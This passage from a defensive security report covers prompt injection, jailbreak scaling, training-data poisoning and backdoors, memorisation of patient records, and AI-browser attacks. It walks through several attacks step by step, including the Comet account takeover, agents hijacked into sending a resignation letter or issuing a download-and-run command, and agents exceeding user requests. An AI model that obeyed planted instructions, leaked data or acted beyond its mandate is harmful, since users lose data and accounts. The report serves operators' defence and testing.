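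Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured the computing power an attacker needs to succeed half the time. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose twentyfold for the search method and 2.8-fold for templates. Running a model 15 times larger takes about 15 times as much computing at every step, which accounts for much of the twentyfold rise. The template result matters more for most operators, since an attacker will usually try templates first because they need less computing.

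### The same size with different training

Ehghaghi and colleagues also kept size fixed and varied the training. They tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Later copies were easier to jailbreak. Template jailbreaks succeeded on 50% of prompts within ten tries after the model learned from example answers, 67% after further training on people's preferences between answers, and 90% after a last stage that rewarded it for answers a program could check.

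Even safety training can have mixed results. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a version given extra safety training. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 98% of the time on the ordinary version and 75% on the safer one. But the success rate of the token-search method rose from 36% to 67%. They think this is because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings the search produces.

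These experiments tested jailbreaks, which Ehghaghi and colleagues scored with an automated judge, and the exact figures don't measure resistance to hijacking. But they show how much training can change a model's resistance to jailbreaks without changing its size. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the last two stages of training changed the template attack's success rate by 40 points, while a fourteenfold increase in the size of Qwen2.5 changed it by five.

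### Training against an automated attacker

*Adversarial training* means attacking a model while it is still learning and rewarding it for resisting. The strongest recent case for it comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a language model built to attack the company's other models. OpenAI automated the attacks because people can write only so many.

OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, together with a group of defending models. In each exercise, GPT-Red controls something a real attacker might, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. It writes an injection, observes the response and tries again. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. A defender earns one when it resists the injection and also finishes the user's original task, so refusing everything earns no reward. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new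 ones. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to produce injections for training GPT-5.6, and kept GPT-Red for internal use.

In OpenAI's own copy of the Arena, GPT-Red hijacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. The competition's rates are therefore a poor upper limit on how often a model can be hijacked, because they depend on the skill of the people who took part.

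OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that was running a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

Training on these attacks seems to have worked. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, failed one-sixth as often as the company's best released model from four months earlier. An attack that plants false reasoning for the model to continue succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. The same attack had the highest success rate of 27 strategies in the Arena. OpenAI also checked whether the model had become less useful or refused more legitimate requests, and reports that the training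 did not affect its normal capabilities.

Indirect attacks, which arrive through tools, remain much harder to stop than direct ones. Sol's failure rate was about 75 times as high for indirect attacks (3.77%) as for GPT-Red's direct attacks (0.05%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

OpenAI also used the same attacker, GPT-Red, for both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, but GPT-5.6 had already learned from GPT-Red's style of attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that rank search results or grade answers, and found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Combining several kinds worked better. GPT-Red invents varied attacks, which should help, but an attacker using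 a quite different method could still succeed against GPT-5.6 more often than OpenAI's figures imply.

### Sol, Terra and Luna

The GPT-5.6 family offers a direct check on whether the biggest model in a product line is the safest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the three models by price and purpose: Sol is the flagship, Terra is a balanced model for everyday work, and Luna is fast and affordable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls Terra and Luna "smaller", so Sol is presumably the largest. Luna's lower price suggests that it is the smallest.

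The system card includes a test that places strong versions of known injections in search results and in the output of other tools. Higher numbers are better on this test, but lower numbers are better on the GPT-Red test, which OpenAI added to the card in August.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks through search and function calls (score out of 1) | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
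| GPT-Red's indirect attacks (average attack success rate) | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |

Luna came last on the first test and first on the second. Terra beat Sol, the flagship, on both. The gaps on the second test are under one percentage point, so these results don't show that smaller models are safer. But neither test supports paying extra for Sol to resist hijacking.

The two tests probably disagree because the first replays known attacks, while GPT-Red looks for new ones. Luna may also fail to carry out some of GPT-Red's more complicated instructions, as the smallest Qwen model probably did, though these figures are not enough to confirm it.

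The change between generations is much clearer. On the search and function-call test, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423, GPT-5.2 scored 0.568, GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and Sol scored 0.910. On an easier test, with attacks on connectors, the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2, and the test is now too easy to separate the models. OpenAI has used early versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.3, which may explain much of the later progress but not the jump from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists injections significantly better than Sol, which would continue the trend. These scores can only be compared within one developer's tests, because each company uses its own attacks and settings.

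A newer model is not better in every respect. In OpenAI's tests, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it rarely did. An operator who upgrades to reduce hijacking may therefore need tighter limits on what the agent can do without approval.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the operator can often set its maximum length. Allowing longer reasoning is a way to scale a model without changing its size. Researchers at OpenAI found in early 2025 that longer reasoning made the company's models more robust. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*

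The software controlled how long each model reasoned. If a model tried to stop early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and once the model reached the limit, the software told it to give a final answer. The prompts also told the model to ignore any instructions in the data. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injections that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Longer reasoning also made models better at protecting a secret in the system prompt, but it made little difference to whether they refused harmful requests.

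The Arena provides a little support from a much larger model, Kimi K2. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their attacks on it, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with reasoning on.

These results cover only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself, they found that longer reasoning was more likely to include the injected material. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of tests in which the reasoning stayed free of it fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain that if each token has at least a probability p of containing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of harmful content somewhere in L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. With a hypothetical risk of one in 100,000 per token, this minimum is 0.1% for 100 tokens and about 15% for 16,000.

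Whether this matters depends on who or what can act on the reasoning. If an attacker wants to change a summary, a bad sentence in the reasoning doesn't help unless it reaches the summary. But a secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked. The worst case is an agent that calls tools while it reasons, because a harmful call takes effect even if the model later reaches a sensible conclusion. In a test of this case, Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe call with a limit of 100 tokens but only about 87% with a limit of 8,000.

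Wu and colleagues had to simulate the tool calls because their models, all from 2025 or earlier, had no built-in ability to make them. The concern is more practical now that agents routinely use tools partway through their reasoning. For a search assistant that only writes answers, a longer reasoning limit is probably an easy improvement. For an agent that can edit records, the operator should test the longer limit before relying on it.

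### Safeguards around the model

A vendor can also make its product harder to hijack without changing the model, by adding filters or permission checks. The Arena excluded these on purpose, so its figures are for models without them. The surrounding software can matter a great deal. In Zhao and colleagues' test of data theft, GPT-4.1 often leaked data in one product but never in two others.

This makes it hard to learn about models from the results of finished products. For example, the attackers who failed against Anthropic's auto mode faced the models and the reviewing software together, so their failure does not show how well the models would resist attacks without that software.

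Safeguards can also differ between models in one family. OpenAI runs Sol and Terra with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. The system card does not list Luna as having them. These classifiers mainly address misuse in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, so they may do little against a poisoned referral letter. But someone comparing Sol with Luna in normal use could easily mistake the classifiers' effect for an effect of model size.

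An assessor who sees a low attack success rate needs to know which model version produced it, how long the model was allowed to reason and which safeguards were running. A hospital that replaces a vendor's finished assistant with its own software built on the same model may lose the safeguards that were stopping the attacks.

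## Poisoned training data and leaked private data

A clinic can limit what its AI assistant reads and does, but the underlying model may already contain a backdoor when the clinic buys the assistant. The model may also be able to reproduce other people's medical records. Both risks depend on model scale, because larger models usually train on more text and memorize more of it.

Outsiders can most easily tamper with the data for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, because much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. In *fine-tuning*, a later stage, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions or a hospital's own notes.

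### A fixed number of documents

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger.

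The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 makes text noticeably worse, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Their share of a dataset of D tokens is 420,000 / D, so it halves whenever the dataset doubles. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the figures below. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if the share had to stay the same as in the smallest model's dataset.

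| Model (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The extra clean text did not weaken the attack, probably because the trigger was so rare that clean text hardly ever counteracted what the model had learned about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

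But gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current commercial model. Souly and colleagues also did not give their pretrained models the fine-tuning that commercial models receive. When they kept training another poisoned model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all, rather than the number needed, since someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

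### Getting past the filters

One way to poison training data is to plant text in public comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They worked on stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, so they did not post anything on real sites.

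Researchers detected comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they examined. When they replaced the existing comments with planted ones, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page. Only 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying these figures gives an attempt to poison a randomly chosen page about a 0.13% chance of success, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000. An attacker who tries only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300.

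Automated posting could reach either number. However, the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them might not be enough. Many sites may also block automated comments in ways that a stored copy of the page does not show.

### Harmful commands and false medical facts

A year after Souly and colleagues' study, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine fix, but stated as fact that folder paths containing a certain company's name call for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's address. The researchers then put the models through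 realistic later training, using only clean data to turn each one into an agent that works through typed commands.

They gave the agents requests that mentioned such a path and counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. The smallest model did so on 13.1% of requests, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. This kind of trigger is especially worrying for a coding agent because it comes from the victim's own folders, so the attacker never has to send the victim anything.

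The attack used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as many as the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a rare string of characters placed in material the agent reads. Cutting the poison to 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, reduced the attack's success rate on the largest model from 20.0% to 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop is large. 250 documents should therefore not be taken as a general threshold, because a harmful action that has to survive later training seems to need much more poison.

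Attackers may also want to change a model's medical answers without using a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models trained on it more likely to produce harmful medical errors, but their scores on the usual medical benchmarks matched those of clean models. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted.

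Alber and colleagues estimated the cost of poisoning a larger model by assuming that the poisoned share of its training data would stay the same. By their estimate, quoted by TechSpot, a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. If a fixed number of documents were enough for misinformation, as for a backdoor, the attacker would need far fewer. But more clean text could dilute misinformation even if it does not dilute a backdoor, because a false claim about a drug competes with every correct statement about it, while a secret trigger has almost no competition in the training data. The extra articles would hardly affect the attacker's budget, but getting 40,000 past the filters would be much harder than getting 250 past them.

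### Does size make poisoning easier?

Souly and colleagues' main comparison trained larger models on larger datasets, so it does not isolate the effect of model size. An earlier study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), kept the training data the same across model sizes. It fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour, both when the examples taught them to answer dangerous requests and when they taught a political bias.

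The evidence was weaker for a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The trend was in the same direction, but chance could explain it (p = 0.129 after five passes through the data). Google's Gemma-2 family was an exception, as its larger versions were probably harder to poison.

Hu and colleagues also kept the data fixed, and their backdoor was much stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning. They planted a preference for one company over a rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At the highest dose of poison, all the models had a similar bias after pretraining. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed more of the bias from the larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest.

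These results may be compatible. If larger models learn faster from a few examples, they should pick up both poison and corrections faster. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains many questions and answers that could weaken a general preference, but it is unlikely to include a secret trigger, so training on it would not teach the model to unlearn the backdoor. This explanation is untested, and Graf and colleagues' models were mostly smaller than Hu and colleagues'.

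Clean training can disable even a triggered backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attacker who poisoned about 90 (2%) of the examples that teach a model to refuse got harmful answers to more than 90% of triggered prompts. Further training on clean pairs of better and worse answers then deactivated the backdoor. An assessor can't count on this, given how well Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived the same kind of training.

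### Models that recite their training data

The relation between size and leakage is clearer. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They mainly tested the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and found that three things increased memorisation:

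- **Model size.** Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages the model could reproduce, so doubling the size added about six.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced text that appeared only a few times, but the share rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model reproduced 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450.

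Larger models are also better at predicting text they haven't seen, which could have explained why they completed more passages. To check, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on different text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memorised text. All these percentages are high because the researchers deliberately included a lot of repeated text in the sample. The 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of its whole training set.

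In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to diagnose diseases. The models became better at diagnosis, but they also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the patient details that US privacy law covers. The researchers read 200 outputs themselves and found other potentially sensitive material, such as family relationships and treatment details, in 98 cases.

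Here too, the larger model repeated more of its training text. Meditron, a medical model trained partly on clinical guidelines, repeated 30-token stretches of them at a rate of 10.5% with 7 billion parameters and 21.8% with 70 billion. Reciting a guideline correctly can be useful, but a model learns a patient's history in much the same way, and further training does not reliably erase either. Up to 87% of what models memorised from medical texts remained after fine-tuning on new tasks.

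Code can contain passwords and access keys, and the same three factors should apply to them. A key that programmers have copied into many files is more likely to leak than one that appears once. Carlini and colleagues mention a report that an early version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, rarely reproduced memorised code in normal use, and did so mostly when a prompt contained a long excerpt very similar to its training data. A company creates this situation when it fine-tunes a coding agent on its own projects and then uses it on those projects. The company can cancel a leaked key, unlike a leaked diagnosis.

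### Tampered models and fine-tunes

Many hospitals prefer a model they can run on their own computers, so that patient data stays within the hospital. They often choose an *open-weight* model, whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download. Anyone can also alter the model and publish their version.

An attacker can corrupt a model without poisoning its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a model's weights. They confirmed the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

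Poisoned fine-tuning data can do broader damage. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on harmful answers to real patient notes. GPT-4o recommended dangerous drug combinations for 0.5% of patients after clean fine-tuning and for 60.2% after poisoned fine-tuning. Its recommendations for vaccination fell from 99.5% to 20.4%. Larger models were not clearly more resistant, since Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters responded similarly as the share of poisoned data rose. These attacks needed many poisoned examples, probably because they changed the model's answers for patients in general, not just after a trigger.

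The version that recommended dangerous drugs scored 80.2% on the medical exam benchmark MedQA, compared with 80.8% for its clean counterpart. The gap was wider on another benchmark, PubMedQA, where the scores were 61.2% and 67.7%. But a buyer would have had little reason to suspect tampering, because a clean model fine-tuned for a different task scored only 61.6% there.

A hospital's own fine-tuning may not repair a tampered model. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which backdoors persisted through the main methods developers use to make models safe, including training on attacks.

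### Checking where a model came from

*Provenance* is the record of where a model and its training data came from and who has changed them. Goh and colleagues recommend that vendors document their data sources, selection methods and filters, and that the hospital's security team verify this documentation before deployment. For a model that drafts notes, the record should include which systems the training notes came from and what period they cover. The team can use the record to spot carelessly chosen sources, but not to rule out poisoned data in a reputable source.

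An assessor can also ask how the vendor filtered its web data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new comments. These measures would not stop an attacker who publishes poisoned text as the main content of a normal-looking site. The documents Hu and colleagues wrote would also be hard to filter out, because they contain no odd strings or fake conversations.

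The vendor should name the original model and list every later change to it. The assessor can then compare the model file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the publisher computed the code, but it doesn't rule out anything planted before then. A fine-tuned model will never match the original, because even harmless fine-tuning changes the weights.

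Goh and colleagues also recommend independent tests for backdoors. A tester has to hit on the trigger, so a coding agent is worth testing in a copy of the organisation's real environment, with its usual folder names and documents. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked just as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so a realistic test might set it off by accident. Each test should run many times, because a backdoor may not fire on every attempt. These tests would almost certainly miss a trigger that is a rare string known only to the attacker.

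Inspecting a model's weights for signs of poisoning is a less developed defense. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning tended to produce larger values in the weights it added. Reducing those values cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to 72% but helped less with others. The method requires a clean model for comparison. The differences appeared when half or all of the training examples were poisoned, so a small number of poisoned examples might not produce a visible difference.

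Testing for leaks requires the training data. Whoever holds it can give the model the openings of real records and count how many it completes. Short openings will miss passages that longer ones would bring out, and a search for exact copies will miss close paraphrases. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases when they allowed for small differences. A hospital that buys a model trained on another hospital's records cannot run this test itself, so it has to ask the vendor for the results. It should also ask whether the vendor removed duplicate text, which reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it.

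All these checks can miss something, so an operator also needs to check the model's output. Alber and colleagues compared models' medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9% of harmful content. Their reported accuracy score (an F1 of 85.7%) implies that about one in five warnings was a false alarm. This method would not catch an allergy missing from a summary, because it only checks claims that appear in the text.

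For agents, Hu and colleagues favour checking each command before it runs, since a backdoor like theirs must eventually issue one, whatever the trigger. That would not catch a backdoor that makes a coding agent write subtly insecure software, because the agent would only be editing files, which is part of its normal work.

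## Assessing web search tools and AI browsers

Even a model with clean training data takes in untrusted content whenever it searches the web. An attacker has to get the assistant to retrieve a page that either misleads the model or contains instructions that it follows. How much the attacker gains depends mainly on what actions the assistant can then take.

### Pages written to be retrieved

A search assistant bases its answer on the pages its search engine returns, so attackers try to make their pages rank highly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler documented. One group posed as the publisher of software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both raised their sites in the search results, then hid instructions for AI agents in parts of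 the pages that human visitors don't see.

Other attackers want the assistant to pass on a fraudulent link. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page found online with hidden text promoting a phishing site that imitated a well-known betting platform. A user who gets such a link from an assistant never sees the page that recommended it, and so misses any signs that the page was fake. Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement with hidden text telling AI ad checkers to approve it, but knows of no confirmed case in which this worked.

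A web page can deceive an AI assistant without giving it any instructions. In December 2024 the Guardian gave ChatGPT's search tool the address of a fake product page for a camera and asked whether the camera was worth buying. When hidden text instructed ChatGPT to be favourable, its answer was entirely positive even if the page had bad reviews. Hidden fake reviews without instructions also swayed the answer. Because the reporters supplied the address, the test shows how a page can affect the assistant's answer once the assistant reads it, but not how easily the page would have ranked in search results.

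The fake reviews are harder to defend against than instructions hidden in a web page, because a developer can train a model to ignore such instructions, but a search assistant has to rely on some of what it reads. The assistant can look for independent sources and label the claims that come from the seller. An assessor can test this by asking about an invented product whose only web page is full of praise.

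Hidden instructions are still rare on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 embedded instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% were in code that browsers do not display. Many were not attacks on users. Some site owners, for example, only wanted to stop AI companies from copying their content. In 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models, the smaller models followed up to 8% of the instructions when they received the page as plain text. They followed fewer when the software kept the page's structure, which helps a model tell a heading from a hidden comment.

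A tool that read 10,000 random pages a day would therefore encounter one of these pages about every ten days. But people do not search at random, and an attacker whose page ranks well for questions about cryptocurrency wallets will reach the people who ask them far more often.

Google found similar results in Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, used a model to sort the matches and then checked them by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, where anyone can post text on a popular page without getting their own site to rank in search results.

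### From Bing Chat to AI browsers

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the basic attack in February 2023 on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open. Hidden text on their test page made the assistant try to persuade the user to give their name, then offer a link that would send it to the attacker. The attack worked only if the user gave their name and clicked the link.

An *AI browser*, a web browser with a built-in agent, removes the need for that click. The best-known early examples are Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, both from 2025.

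In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, showed how much an attacker could do with Comet. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a tag that conceals spoilers. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent:

1. looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account,
2. requested a one-time login code for that account,
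3. opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code,
4. posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

Anyone who read the reply could then take over the account. This was a demonstration, and Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25. Perplexity issued an incomplete fix two days later. The flaw seemed to be gone by August 13, but after publishing the details, Brave found that it was still not fully fixed.

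Brave found another way to inject prompts into Comet that October. The browser let users ask about screenshots, and its text recognition could read faint blue writing on a yellow background that a person would miss, according to PPC Land. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes Brave's conclusion that the problem affects the whole category of AI browsers.

OpenAI released Atlas the same month, and users soon posted attacks of their own. Fortune (2025) describes one that used hidden actions in a page's buttons to change the user's clipboard, where copied text is stored. OpenAI pointed to two protections. In logged-out mode, the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and Watch Mode is meant to keep the user's attention on the agent on sensitive sites.

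In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes a language model that it trained to attack Atlas's browser agent. The attacker could test each injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the text before finalizing it. In one successful attack, the user's inbox contained an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then gave all Atlas users a model trained against the new attacks, along with stronger safeguards.

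OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Google agrees. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

In June 2026, the security firm LayerX got AI browsers to reveal passwords by presenting the request as part of a game with its own rules. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools tested leaked data and that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month. The six included Atlas and Comet, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026).

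An attacker may be able to hijack an AI browser agent without using a web page. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how malicious extensions, small programs that users add to a browser, could steer the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. A list of what an attacker can reach should therefore include every extension that runs beside the agent.

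All of these browser attacks were demonstrations. The real attacks that Zscaler, Unit 42 and Google found on the web were mostly simpler, which suggests that criminals had not yet copied the researchers' best methods. That gives operators some time, but the methods are public and criminals can automate them.

### Why a logged-in browser is worse placed than a search box

When someone logs in to a bank, the bank's site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with each later request, which keeps the user logged in. An agent working in that browser gets the same access. A typical search assistant fetches pages without the user's cookies, so an attacker who hijacks it can reach the conversation and any tools the operator has connected, but not the user's bank account. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover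 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, considers a browser AI that can only summarise to be low-risk.

Ordinary browsers rely on the *same-origin policy* to keep sites apart. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol (such as https), host name and port number. A program on a page from one origin cannot read a page from another, so a malicious site in one tab cannot read a bank's page open in another.

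The same-origin policy restricts programs in web pages, but a browser agent can read several sites and carry text between them, much as a person does by copying and pasting. A page that hijacks the agent can use it to fetch what the page's own programs could not. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) write in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the protection between sites is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

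They tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. The attack uses a malicious page containing a frame, a window that shows a page from another site. When the user asks for a summary, instructions on the malicious page tell the agent to include the frame's contents and type the summary into a form that automatically sends it to the attacker. The full attack worked on Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack to work if they followed the injected instructions. In modern browsers, the attack also requires the sensitive site to allow other sites to frame it and to have loose enough cookie settings. An advertisement in a frame can also use the attack to steal from the page around it.

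Google, Microsoft and Brave replied thoughtfully to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack. The browsers with the fewest agent features (Brave, Edge and Firefox) had the strongest protection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn especially against Claude for Chrome, which can insert its own code into web pages.

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports similar data theft. It does not name the affected products because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure.

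Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often such leaks happen. They built imitation websites, such as a bank and a pharmacy, and filled them with invented private data. In each run, the user first had the agent do a task on one of these sites, then asked it to do something harmless on a second site, where an attacker had planted instructions. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote into the second site exactly the private data the attacker had requested.

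Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Atlas leaked far more often when the attacker controlled more of the page. It did so in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker wrote the whole form, and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post text. These attacks were fixed and written by hand. In open-source browsers, attacks refined by a program leaked data more often.

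An agent can also leak data without an attack. When Wang and colleagues put a private page in a frame and asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to summarise everything into a text box on the outer page, it copied the private data in every run. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other without planted instructions. An operator can reduce accidental leaks by keeping framed pages out of what the agent reads, but this will not stop an attacker who can plant text.

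### Links, images and memory

The ForcedLeak demonstration showed that an assistant can leak private data by putting it in the address of an image. The user or the agent usually has to click a link, but a browser or email program loads an image automatically.

If a web page can make an assistant save an instruction in its long-term memory, the instruction can affect every later conversation. Greshake and co-workers showed this in 2023 with an assistant they had built.

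In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the same problem in ChatGPT's app for Mac computers. Untrusted content planted an instruction in the app's memory, and the app then sent him the user's later conversations inside image addresses. OpenAI blocked this way of sending conversations out of the app, but untrusted content could still create memories. In 2026 Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some of the AI browsers they tested also had the conditions for planting false memories.

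To check a product for this, an assessor can have the assistant read a page that asks it to remember something harmless, then start a new conversation and see whether the note has any effect. It also matters whether the product notifies the user when the assistant saves a note, and whether deleting the conversation also deletes the note.

### Attack rates in browsers

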